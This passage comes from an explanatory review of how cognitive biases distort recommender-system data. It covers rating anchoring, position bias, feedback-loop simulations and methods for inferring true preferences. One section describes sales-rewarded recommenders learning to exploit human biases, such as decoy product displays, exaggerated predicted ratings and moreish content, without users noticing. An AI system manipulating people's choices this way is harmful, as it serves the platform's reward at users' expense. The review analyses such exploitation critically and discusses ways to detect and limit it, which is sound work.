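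That guarantee assumes an unlimited number of ratings, but a seller may only need the error to last a few weeks. Suppose the film's distributor posts ten fake 5-star ratings before anyone else rates it. After 100 sincere ratings, the mean is still 0.43 stars too high with *a* = 0.35, compared with 0.18 without anchoring.

Xie and colleagues suggest giving recent ratings more weight. If the second rating counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, the errors in the illustration become 0.70, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.20. When they fitted their model to real ratings, suitable weights of this kind sped up convergence by 41 percent on Amazon and 62 percent on TripAdvisor, where herding appeared stronger. But with independent ratings, weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on make the typical chance error in a long series about 15 percent larger than in a plain mean.

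### When an error cuts off its own correction

The illustration also assumes that people keep watching the film whatever rating the site displays. A recommender may instead stop showing films with low predictions. Suppose a film deserves 4 stars, but the recommender predicts 2 and shows it once as a trial. It will show the film again only if the mean rating is at least 3.5. An unanchored viewer would give the film 4 stars, and the recommender would show it again. A viewer with *a* = 0.35 would give it 3.3, and the recommender would stop showing it. Overestimates are easier to correct, because the recommender keeps showing the film and collecting ratings.

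Position bias can make an error permanent too. Suppose film A is at rank 1, where every user sees it, and film B is at rank 5, where only 40 percent do. If 30 percent of users want A and 60 percent want B, A gets clicks from 30 percent of users and B from 24 percent. A recommender that ranks films by raw click rates will therefore leave A on top in every round.

### Simulating polluted ratings

Real recommenders make separate predictions for each user based on ratings of many items, so an error about one film can affect predictions about others. Meizi Zhou, Jingjing Zhang and Gediminas Adomavicius simulated this process in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance* (*Information Systems Research*, 2024).

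*Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021) describes the framework behind it. A program creates simulated users with known tastes and a catalogue of items. In each round, some of the users consume a recommended item, decide on a rating and may submit it. The recommender adds the submitted ratings to its database and makes new predictions. To study preference bias, the researchers let the displayed predictions influence the ratings. Because the program has each user's unbiased preference, it can measure the recommender's real error, which the biased ratings would understate.

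Over time, the bias made predictions less accurate and led users to consume items that were less varied and suited them less well. The harm grew faster than the bias. In the illustration, stronger anchoring both makes the first error larger and makes it fade more slowly, which may be one reason.

The harm was greater for less popular items and for items with less distinctive content. An unpopular item has fewer later ratings to dilute an early mistake. The effect on less distinctive items is harder to explain, but a recommender that predicts ratings partly from similar items may spread errors between them.

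The study's 2022 working-paper version also covers deliberate manipulation. Briefly altering the recommendations for a few items made the damage from preference bias substantially worse and had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. This doesn't contradict the convergence proof, because Xie and colleagues consider a single product that keeps receiving ratings, whereas manipulating recommendations also changes which items people try, and so which items receive ratings.

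The simulation shows the direction of the harm fairly clearly, but the size of the harm depends on how the simulated users respond. Researchers have measured how people respond to a displayed rating in a single laboratory session, but they have not followed real users through repeated rounds of biased ratings and retraining.

### Feedback loops with no bias in the user

Retraining can narrow what people see even if displayed ratings and positions don't influence them. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated users who picked one of 30 recommended items completely at random in each round. Their ratings varied slightly around 4 stars, whatever the item. Some of the recommenders still became less diverse and more biased towards popular items over time.

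These users chose every place in the list equally often, so a preference for the top could not have caused the change. The recommender offered them only items it already favoured, then learned from their choices. Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two ways of reordering the lists. One made more room for less popular items, and the other matched the mix of popular and unpopular items to each user's history. With suitable settings, the benefits lasted through repeated retraining.

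Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They simulated two years of shopping and retrained each recommender every month. For each purchase, simulated shoppers either chose from 20 recommended categories or ignored the recommender, and the researchers varied how often they did each. The table compares shoppers who always followed the recommendations with shoppers who never did, for the two recommenders that differed most.

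| Measure | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between the categories each person bought | Down 11% | Down 35% |
| Diversity of all purchases combined | Down 28% | About the same |
| Similarity between different people's purchases | Up 110% | Down 33% |

With LightGCN, purchases became concentrated in the 20 most popular categories. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the first row as a rise in individual diversity, but their measure only records how evenly people spread purchases across the categories they bought from. A shopper who buys equally often from the same few popular categories gets a high score.

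The simulation probably exaggerates what would happen in a real shop. Shoppers who followed the recommender chose each category with a probability proportional to the recommender's score, so their tastes played no separate part. Each retraining used the latest four months of purchases, so if shoppers always accepted recommendations, the recommender would soon be learning only from choices its own scores had produced. Barlacchi and colleagues also left out price sensitivity and brand loyalty, which would give real shoppers reasons to ignore recommendations.

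Other simulations let the loop change what users like. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulated 50 users who were recommended only action and horror films. As they scrolled, they tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and to rate very different genres lower. This resembles the known tendency of people to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but the models may have learned about that effect from descriptions of it, so their behaviour is weak evidence about real viewers. The master's thesis *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Interaction Feedback Loop* (Banyik, 2025) found moderate evidence that preferences reinforced themselves, especially without measures to promote diversity.

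### One choice rule for everybody

Most such simulations give every user the same rule for choosing. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested this approach by comparing simulated choices with the real viewing histories of 2,461 MovieLens users. They divided 2009 and 2010 into 24 rounds. In each round, a recommender retrained and offered every user ten films, and one of 14 rules determined which films the user chose. For example, some rules always chose the top two films, some chose at random, and some favoured popular films.

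With one standard recommender, the most successful rule was the best for only 25.8 percent of users at matching the genres in their real histories. Ungruh and colleagues then assigned each user the rule that had fitted them best. With three of the four other recommenders they tried, this "mosaic" matched people's genres better on average than any single rule.

The 25.8 percent figure may make users look more varied than they are. Three of the rules had nearly identical average scores, between 0.870 and 0.871 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of these three was best for 55.5 percent of users. The mosaic's advantage was also small. With one recommender, it scored 0.878, compared with 0.873 for the best single rule. The researchers picked each user's rule using the same two years of viewing they tested it on, which would tend to inflate even this advantage.

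Rules may score well on this measure because they produce few choices. Taken literally, the formula for the winning rule has users choose a film about once every three rounds, or eight films in two years. Their simulated profiles would then consist mostly of films they had really watched before the simulation began, so the genres would match well even if the eight simulated choices were poor. A different measure supports this suspicion. It counts the rounds in which a simulated user chose at least one film that the real user watched in that period, and no rule scored above 4.2 percent.

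The general criticism still matters for anchoring, because anchor strength varies widely between people. Suppose a recommender predicts how a user will rate westerns from the mean of that user's earlier ratings of westerns, and begins with an error of 2 stars. If every user has an anchor strength of *a* = 0.35, the error after ten ratings is 0.17 stars. If half of them have *a* = 0 and the other half have *a* = 0.7, the average error is 0.38 stars, although the average anchor strength is the same. A simulation with identical users would therefore underestimate the average error by more than half.

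### How a recommender learns to use a bias

A recommender that controls how products are presented, as well as learning from biased choices, can learn which displays make the bias stronger. Suppose an online shop rewards an algorithm for sales and lets it choose which two products appear beside a coffee machine. When both products are cheaper than the machine, 3.0 percent of visitors buy the machine, compared with 3.3 percent when one is cheaper and the other more expensive. The algorithm tries both displays and increasingly uses the second.

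The algorithm needs only a record of displays and sales to learn to use the compromise effect. It doesn't have to be told about the effect or have any representation of human psychology. A laboratory study with a few hundred participants would not detect a difference this small, but about 50,000 visits to each display would usually reveal it. A large shop could therefore learn to use effects that researchers have trouble detecting.

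Repeated training could exploit other biases in the same way. If an algorithm could set the displayed predicted rating and were rewarded for sales, training would favour exaggerated predictions, since higher predictions made people offer more in the song experiments. In the two-selves model, an algorithm rewarded for session length would tend to choose content that is more moreish.

Rewarding longer-term success might discourage some of these tactics. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems at Adobe that count clicks per visitor instead of clicks per visit. Suppose 100 people visit a site once and 40 click an advert. Under another strategy, the same people visit five times each and click 100 times in total. The first strategy has twice the click rate per visit, but the second gets 2.5 times as many clicks per person.

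A tactic that annoys people and drives them away would score badly on this measure, but one they never notice would still score well because the measure counts clicks regardless of their cause. Theocharous and colleagues also argue that the next generation of recommenders must incorporate human cognitive biases. An algorithm that can predict a bias could correct for it or use it to win more clicks, depending on what its designers reward.

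### Separating an item's appeal from its neighbours

Nota, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Contrast Effect Exploitation in Recommendations*, propose a way to limit this for contrast effects, a term they use broadly enough to include the compromise effect. In their online shop, the recommender picks a target item and displays it with two similar ones. It earns a reward of 1 if the customer buys the target and 0 otherwise. The method works as follows:

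1. It treats the probability of a purchase as the sum of two parts, the target's own appeal and a boost from its neighbours.
2. It gives each group of three items a distance score, based on how similar they are.
3. It assumes that the boost depends only on this score and follows the same curve for every item. The curve can have a peak, for instance where the neighbours are neither too similar nor too different.
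4. It uses regression to estimate the shared curve and a separate number for each item's own appeal.
5. It chooses the target by its estimated own appeal, plus an allowance for uncertainty so that it keeps trying items it knows little about.
6. It then chooses the neighbours and adds the customer's response to the data.

The recommender has to keep varying the neighbours, because if the distance score were always the same, the regression could not separate an item's own appeal from the effect of distance on its sales. The distance that gives no boost can remain unknown, because adding the same amount to every item's appeal leaves their order unchanged.

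An invented example with two kettles shows what the method changes:

| | Buyers without any boost | Largest boost from neighbours | Buyers with that boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle A | 2% | 2 points | 4% |
| Kettle B | 3% | 0.5 points | 3.5% |

An ordinary sales-maximising algorithm promotes A, while the corrected one promotes B and loses one sale in eight. Nota and colleagues also offer a compromise that averages the two scores with a weight β. With β = 0.5, A gets 3 and B gets 3.25, so the shop promotes B. If A's boost were 3.5 points, its average would rise to 3.75 and the shop would promote A. Under the compromise, the shop gives up the boost only when doing so loses few sales.

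Despite the paper's title, even the fully corrected version still uses contrast effects. Once it has chosen B, it looks for the neighbours that sell B best. With the correction, the boost no longer affects which kettle the shop promotes, but it still influences the customer. A shop that also wanted to avoid that could choose the neighbours at random, which would supply the variation that the regression needs as well.

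Nota and colleagues tested three algorithms in a simulated shop based on Amazon reviews, averaging the results over ten runs. The ordinary algorithm came close to the highest possible sales, but the items it promoted still had less appeal of their own than the best available ones. The corrected algorithm nearly eliminated that shortfall but lost some sales. With β = 0.5, the shop sold practically as much as with the ordinary algorithm and promoted somewhat better items. The paper presents these results as graphs and gives no figure for the sales lost with the full correction.

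The simulated customers responded to neighbours according to a bell-shaped curve, which suited the method's assumptions. Real customers may not fit them as well. In the film experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, the decoy's effect reversed when the list was personalised, so a single curve could not describe both kinds of list. Nota and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether contrast effects exist in such shops and whether the method works on realistic ones.

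### Simulation, laboratory and deployed systems

Only simulations have therefore shown a recommender learning to exploit contrast effects. The closest laboratory evidence comes from Agan and colleagues, who trained a model on hurried film choices. When the model ranked films for new participants, it increased their own-group favouritism. But it had learned only to predict choices, and did not try out different displays to find which produced the most clicks.

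Deployed systems, such as the Google thumbnail system that Han and colleagues describe, experiment with displays. The published results do not show whether any of that system's gains came from a behavioural bias.

Facebook (2021) also provides some direct evidence about feedback loops on a real platform. It reports that recommenders can amplify the preferences of users who behave in certain ways. In an experiment designed to counter this, users saw less problematic content and overall engagement rose by 2 percent. However, the experiment concerned the amplification of existing preferences and did not test whether the recommender had learned to trigger a bias through what it displayed.

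None of these studies shows a deployed recommender learning to choose displays that exploit a bias. This is only weak evidence that recommenders don't do so, since outsiders rarely know which displays a platform has tried. But an algorithm can learn to exploit an effect only where it exists, and decoys made no detectable difference on the flight-comparison site studied by Rafai and colleagues.

A shop could look for exploitation by choosing the neighbouring products at random for some customers and comparing sales and returns with those of customers who see the algorithm's choices. If the algorithm's choices raised sales but a larger share of buyers returned the product, the algorithm would probably be leading people to buy things they didn't want. An unchanged return rate would not rule out exploitation, because neighbouring products, like persuasive wording, can change what people choose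 without leaving them disappointed.

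## Models that infer the preference behind a choice

Most corrections for biased behaviour deal with one distortion at a time, such as the extra clicks that items get at the top of a list. A more ambitious approach models how preference and bias combine to produce a choice, then works backwards from recorded choices to the preference.

### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks how quickly its owner eats Doritos and orders larger and larger bags, although the owner had always bought small ones to limit the temptation. The pantry predicts the owner's behaviour correctly, but it was meant to learn their preferences, and more data on eating would not help it do that.

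Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work back from behaviour to a mental state. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return, and the crew need the speed of sound in the water to turn that time into a distance. If an echo takes two seconds to return and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away. If the crew use the wrong speed, every distance is wrong, however many echoes they record. A recommender likewise needs a model of how preferences turn into clicks, and collecting more clicks won't correct errors in that model.

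A model can be useful even if it infers only part of the preference behind a choice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of correcting for position bias, which improved search rankings even though it recovers only a small part of what a searcher was thinking.

They also suggest comparing quick behaviour with more deliberate behaviour, much as Agan and colleagues do. Even commenting is partly automatic, so the analyst has to extrapolate to a fully deliberate choice. Suppose favouritism towards the user's own group is 6 points in clicks, which score 3 on a scale of automaticity, and 4 points in comments, which score 2. A straight line through these points reaches zero favouritism at zero automaticity, so all of the favouritism would be bias. If the line instead flattens out as automaticity falls, some favouritism would remain in a fully deliberate choice and would count as a real preference.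 The data contain no fully deliberate choices, so the analyst has to rely on psychological theory to decide which shape is right.

### Separating interest from conformity

Two people may buy the same bicycle, one for its tyres and gears and the other because it is a bestseller. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, try to tell such buyers apart. Their method, DICE, gives every user and every item two lists of numbers, one for interest and one for conformity (the tendency to follow other people). Each pair of lists produces a score, as in matrix factorisation, and the method adds the two:

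total score = interest score + conformity score

A total of 5 could be 4 + 1 or 1 + 4, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sum alone has "infinite solutions". To get around this, they look for cases where a user chose a less popular item over a more popular one.

Suppose a user picks an obscure film over a hit. If conformity gives the hit an advantage of 0.8, the obscure film's interest score must be more than 0.8 higher than the hit's for it to have the higher total. If the user picks the hit instead, they could be more interested in either film.

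Training compares pairs of items, one chosen and one not, using the BPR formula for the probability that one item beats another. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 0.13 if the right item leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. DICE combines four losses:

1. The click loss covers all pairs and pushes the chosen item's total score above the other's.
2. The interest loss covers only pairs in which the chosen item is the less popular one, and pushes its interest score above the other's.
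3. The conformity loss covers all pairs and pushes up the conformity score of the more popular item, whichever one the user chose.
4. The discrepancy loss pushes the interest numbers and the conformity numbers apart, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The full loss is

*L* = *L*(click) + 0.1 × [*L*(interest) + *L*(conformity)] + 0.01 × *L*(discrepancy)

At first, training uses only pairs with a large gap in popularity, because the assumption about conformity is most likely to hold for these pairs. The required gap and the weight of 0.1 both shrink by 10% after each pass through the data.

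Zheng and colleagues tested DICE on 1.4 million records from MovieLens and 2.2 million from Netflix. They counted a five-star rating as a click and any lower rating as no click. They drew test films with a probability inversely related to popularity, to imitate a service that shows every film equally often. The table gives the share of test films that each method placed in a user's top twenty, with matrix factorisation as the underlying recommender.

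| Method | MovieLens | Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.9% | 11.2% |
| Best version of IPS, weighting by popularity | 14.1% | 11.2% |
| DICE | 16.3% | 12.6% |

With a newer underlying recommender, DICE beat the best version of IPS by about 23 percent on both datasets.

The gain depended heavily on the choice of pairs. When Zheng and colleagues trained DICE on random pairs, its MovieLens result fell to 12.7 percent, slightly worse than with no correction. Removing the conformity loss made little difference to accuracy. Comparing DICE with an ordinary recommender trained on the same popularity-based pairs would show how much the two separate lists contribute.

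The test also doesn't show that DICE recovered users' interests. DICE ranks films by the total score, which includes conformity, and the test measures how well it predicts five-star ratings. Including fewer popular films in the test set doesn't change why people gave the ratings, so some five-star ratings may still be anchored to a high displayed average.

### When popular items are popular for a reason

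DICE depends on knowing in advance that the more popular an item is, the more strongly people are drawn to it. Zheng and colleagues checked whether it had separated interest from conformity by ranking films using each one alone. When the lists contained more than 40 films, the conformity ranking overlapped by more than 50 percent with a list of the most popular films. The interest ranking had almost no overlap with that list.

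They take this as a sign of success, but it could equally be a sign of failure. A film that nearly everyone would love on its merits should become popular and score highly on interest. The conformity loss raises a hit's conformity score whatever the reason for its popularity, so the interest score must be lower to produce the same total. If hits are often better films, DICE will treat part of their quality as conformity.

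DICE makes the opposite error with users who avoid hits. If someone picks an obscure film because it is obscure, DICE will treat the choice as evidence of a strong interest in the film's subject.

A later method, *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023), keeps the division into interest and conformity, although it mentions quality as another cause of choices. Adding a third list for quality would not by itself separate quality from conformity, because a good film and a fashionable one can have the same record of clicks.

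### Learning from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) infers users' preferences from when they return to a platform. (This is not the group that studied trust bias in Gmail.) Session length is ambiguous because, in the two-selves model of a feed, either self can make a session longer. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a session that only satisfied an impulse may bring the user back soon but has no lasting effect, while a worthwhile session keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

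They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The user's rate of visits at any moment is

rate = *μ* + the sum over past sessions of [*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*)]

Here *μ* is the rate without any influence from past sessions, and *s* is the time since a given session. That session directly triggers *a*₁ extra visits on average through impulse and *a*₂ through its value to the user. These effects fade at rates *b*₁ and *b*₂ respectively, and the model assumes that the impulsive effect fades faster.

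This invented example uses the decay rates from the paper's simulations, 4 and 1, with time in days. The impulsive session has *a*₁ = 0.4 and *a*₂ = 0.1, and the worthwhile session has *a*₁ = 0.1 and *a*₂ = 0.4.

| Time since the session | Added visits per day, impulsive session | Added visits per day, worthwhile session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
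| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session triggers half an extra visit in total, but the timing of these visits differs between sessions. A platform that only counted return visits could not tell the sessions apart.

The method works as follows:

1. It describes each session by the average of the numbers that represent its items, which it takes as known.
2. It gives the user two lists of numbers, one for moreishness and one for utility. Their inner products with the session's numbers determine *a*₁ and *a*₂.
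3. It adjusts the two lists, the decay rates and *μ* to minimise the loss, which is the expected number of visits over the whole period minus the sum of ln(rate) at the times of the actual visits. The first part penalises the model for expecting visits that never happened, and the second rewards it for a high rate when the user did come.
4. It ranks items by the utility list alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this procedure recovers the correct numbers under certain conditions. The two decay rates must differ, the sessions must be varied enough to cover every dimension of the user's taste, and the content of a session must not depend on when the user visited before. Many platforms would break the last condition, for example by saving their best recommendations for people who have been away for a week.

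The only tests used simulated visits that followed the model exactly. The estimates of moreishness and utility were very poor when the two decay rates were equal and improved as the rates moved apart. When moreishness and utility conflicted even slightly, ranking by engagement gave users about half the utility that the new method did.

These tests used an unrealistic amount of data. To study the decay rates, Agarwal and colleagues simulated 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues mention that a platform could pool data from similar users, but it would then have to know which users were similar.

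### What a slow return means

Even with perfect data, the proof shows only that the model can separate a fast effect from a slow one. The model assumes that the slow effect reflects utility. A compulsive habit that brings someone back every evening for months would also produce a slow effect, and the method would then rank the habit-forming content highest. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addiction out of their model.

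Agarwal and colleagues' method could also undervalue content that solves a problem, because someone who learns from a video how to fix a dripping tap may have no reason to return for a year. They cite evidence that satisfaction and long-term retention go together, and expect their method to point in the right direction on average. That is plausible for entertainment and news, where people who like a service have a reason to use it again, but less so for repair videos or job advertisements.

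Using return visits as evidence of utility is also different from trying to maximise them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could gain daily users with very moreish content, because people also return on impulse.

### Combining ratings with choices

A more recent method adds ratings to the record of choices. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user: its enrichment *u*, which is the value the user really gets from it, and its temptation *v*, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what users choose and how they rate:

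choice score = *c* × *u* + (1 − *c*) × *v*

rating score = *f* × *u* + (1 − *f*) × *v*

The method assumes that *f* is larger than *c*, because people usually reflect more when they rate a film than when they pick one. If both weights are known, a film's enrichment and temptation can be calculated from its rating score and choice score. For example, if *f* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.25, a film with a rating score of 6 and a choice score of 4 would have an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 3.

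The weights matter a great deal, as a comparison with a second film shows:

| | Rating score | Choice score | Enrichment if *f* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.25 | Enrichment if *f* = 1 and *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First film | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Second film | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Whether the first film is better or worse for the user depends on the weights. Swapping them, so that *f* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.75, also fits the film's scores perfectly, but gives it an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7. Only the assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices rules out the swapped weights.

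In practice the method has to estimate the weights as well. It does so by representing each user and item with only a few numbers, which limits how many explanations can fit the data. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. The rating loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The choice loss applies whenever an option the user passed over has a higher estimated choice score than the one they picked, and equals the difference. (The paper prints the choice loss with the opposite sign, which would reward such errors and is presumably a slip.)

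Anwar and colleagues don't simply recommend the most enriching item, because the user may never choose it. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The method instead ranks each item by

P(chosen) × *u* + (1 − P(chosen)) × (average enrichment of whatever the user would do otherwise)

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the user will choose a documentary with an enrichment of 9, and an 80 percent chance that they will choose a light science programme with an enrichment of 6, if each is recommended. If the user would otherwise gamble online, with an enrichment of 2, the documentary scores 3.4 and the science programme 5.2. If the user would otherwise revise for an exam, with an enrichment of 8, the documentary scores 8.2 and the science programme 6.4, so the documentary is the better recommendation even though the user will probably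 ignore it.

In simulations, this method gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. Anwar and colleagues also used real MovieLens ratings, but the dataset doesn't record which films users passed over, so they simulated the recommendations. They assumed temptation had no effect on ratings, estimated everything else with their own method and used those estimates as the true values for the users in the test. The result therefore shows that the ranking rule works for users who fit the model, but not that the method correctly separated enrichment from temptation in real people, whose ratings may also reflect an anchor or a good mood.

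### Comparing choices from different sets

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models a person who deliberates with probability *α* and picks their favourite option. Otherwise, the person chooses on impulse, and each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its appeal. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover *α*, the order of preference and the impulsive appeal of each option. The method requires choices from several subsets of the same options, but no ratings or return visits.

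An invented example with three films shows how this is possible:

| Films shown | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 36% | 64% | – |
| A and C | 85% | – | 15% |
| B and C | – | 80% | 20% |
| A, B and C | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose that B is the favourite. When all three films are on the screen, people then pick A or C only on impulse, so A's impulsive appeal is three times C's. If people choosing between only A and C always acted on impulse, C would get 25 percent. It gets 15 percent, so people must choose on impulse 60 percent of the time (0.15 / 0.25) and deliberate the other 40 percent. Subtracting the 40 points that come from deliberate choices from B's 60 leaves 20, so the impulsive appeals of A, B and C are in the ratio 30 to 20 to 10. A therefore has the most impulsive appeal, even though people prefer B.

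The other possibilities don't fit. If A were the favourite, for example, the same reasoning would predict that B gets 67 percent of the choices when shown with A, instead of 64. Detecting a difference that small requires more than a thousand choices, all from people who choose in the same way.

The data determine all the numbers in Masatlioglu and Vu's formula, but not which of them represent the person's preference. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the formula also describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability *α* and otherwise chooses for themselves. In that case, B is just the film that the recommender put first, and A may be the one people like best.

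### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a preference and a decision rule, which includes all the person's biases and turns the preference into behaviour. An observer records only the behaviour. Suppose a user clicks film A when A is above film B. At least five explanations fit:

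| Explanation | Click when A is on top | Click when B is on top |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and picks what they prefer | A | A |
| Prefers B but is drawn to whatever is on top | A | B |
| Prefers A but is drawn to whatever is on top | A | B |
| Prefers B but always picks what they like less | A | A |
| Has no preference and just clicks A | A | A |

The general case has a one-line proof. For any behaviour, there is a decision rule that produces it whatever the person's preference, so every preference fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help.

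The consequences could be serious if a system acts on its guess about a user's preference. According to an earlier result, whatever the system does, some possible preference would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually favour simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its preference and decision rule. Any such program can also generate the behaviour, so a program that describes only the behaviour need not be much longer. Adding a few lines to that program turns it into an explanation in which the user has no preference and simply behaves that way, so empty explanations like this are always among the simplest.

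Favouring the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a preference from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the preference and the decision rule leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The new program describes someone who wants the opposite and always acts against that want, as in the fourth row of the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to include details such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this, but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on it.

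Clicks provide no evidence against the explanation that users always pick the film they like less. Nobody who builds a recommender would believe it, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people reject it because of "normative assumptions", meaning what they already assume about human beings. Absurd explanations like this one are therefore less of a practical problem than reasonable ones, such as whether the user picked film B because it was their favourite or because the recommender promoted it.

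Beliefs create a similar ambiguity. A user who skips a film may dislike it or may wrongly think it is four hours long. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't separate preferences from beliefs, but that knowing one helps identify the other. For instance, if a tennis player wants only to win the game, their choice of serves can reveal what they believe about their chances.

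Impatience also makes it hard to infer preferences from choices. People often plan on Monday to watch a documentary on Friday, then choose a comedy on the day. Economists describe this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour of such people doesn't contain enough information to work out which course of action would be best for them.

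### What breaks the tie

**Randomised presentation** rules out some of the explanations in the table. Suppose a platform shows the two films in random order, and 70 percent of users click A when it is above B and 40 percent when it is below. Averaged over both positions, A gets 55 percent, so more users seem to prefer A. This conclusion still assumes that people tend to pick what they like, because shuffling cannot rule out the fourth and fifth explanations. If every user clicks whatever is on top, shuffling reveals the bias but not which film they prefer.

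Masatlioglu and Vu rely on seeing **the same choice under several conditions**. The conditions must change the bias without changing the preference. Hurried and unhurried conditions meet this requirement when people choose a film to watch at the weekend, but not when they choose a video to watch right now, because someone in a hurry may actually prefer a shorter one. An analyst who treated the whole difference as bias would then recommend videos that are too long.

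Some biases remain hidden even when an observer intervenes. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider users who learn from experience but misjudge it. Suppose half the videos on a channel are good, and a user remembers all the good ones correctly but also remembers 40 percent of the bad ones as good, so that 70 percent seem good overall. They prove that this user's choices will look exactly like those of an unbiased user on a channel where 70 percent of the videos are good. In simulations, several classifiers that tried to tell biased from unbiased users by their choices alone were right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

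Biechy and colleagues then simulated users with confirmation bias, who discount a bad experience with something they expect to be good. An observer can expose this bias by making one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users give up on it, while biased users keep choosing it. It took 16 forced failures in a row to separate the two groups reliably. The test can't detect users who overlook some of their good experiences but judge the bad ones correctly, because they judge forced failures as everyone else does. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures would drive real users away, and that platforms should never fabricate outcomes.

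**Outside knowledge of the bias** underlies DICE, the affine correction for trust in a ranking, and the counterfactual correction for clickbait. A wrong assumption about the bias can reverse the answer. Suppose the platform in the shuffling example had always put A on top, so the analyst had only the 70 percent figure. Subtracting the top position's true advantage of 15 points gives the correct result, 55 percent preferring A. An analyst who believed the advantage was 25 points would get 45 percent and conclude that more users prefer B.

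How far people can depart from the assumed model of behaviour before the inferred preferences become faulty depends on the model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out the exact limit for several standard models. In this example, the analyst gets the order right as long as the assumed advantage is below 20 points.

Return visits and ratings provide a second kind of data, which helps only if the bias affects it differently from choices. Return times can't separate moreishness from utility if both effects fade at the same rate, and ratings can't separate temptation from enrichment if people are just as impulsive when they rate as when they choose. The analyst must also know which kind of data is closer to the preference. If people rated worthy documentaries highly to look cultured, and their viewing choices better reflected what they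 valued, the method of Anwar and colleagues would wrongly treat the ratings as the better guide.

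## What counts as a true preference, and what asking users adds

Whether ratings or choices better reveal a preference depends partly on what a preference is. So far, *u* has stood for how much a user values an item on reflection, which assumes that every user has such a value and that biases only hide it. Some psychologists and philosophers dispute that assumption, and under their alternative accounts a bias correction should estimate something different.

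### Stable tastes behind biased responses

The case for a hidden *u* is easiest to make with position bias. Moving a film from fifth place to first gets it more clicks but doesn't make it more enjoyable, so the extra clicks must come from something other than the user's taste.

Tastes also look fairly stable. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1,444 cases in which a member of the film site MovieLens rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 and were identical in 49 percent of cases. If tastes are this steady, a correction should aim for the response the user would have given without the bias.

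Members may have remembered their first rating, though, or wanted to seem consistent, so agreement between the two answers does not prove that they had a preference before giving the first one.

### Values made up in the act of choosing

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue that people often have no settled value for a product until they have to decide about it. In their experiment, 55 business students saw six products. For each one, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, which is effectively arbitrary. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could commit them to a real purchase.

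| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

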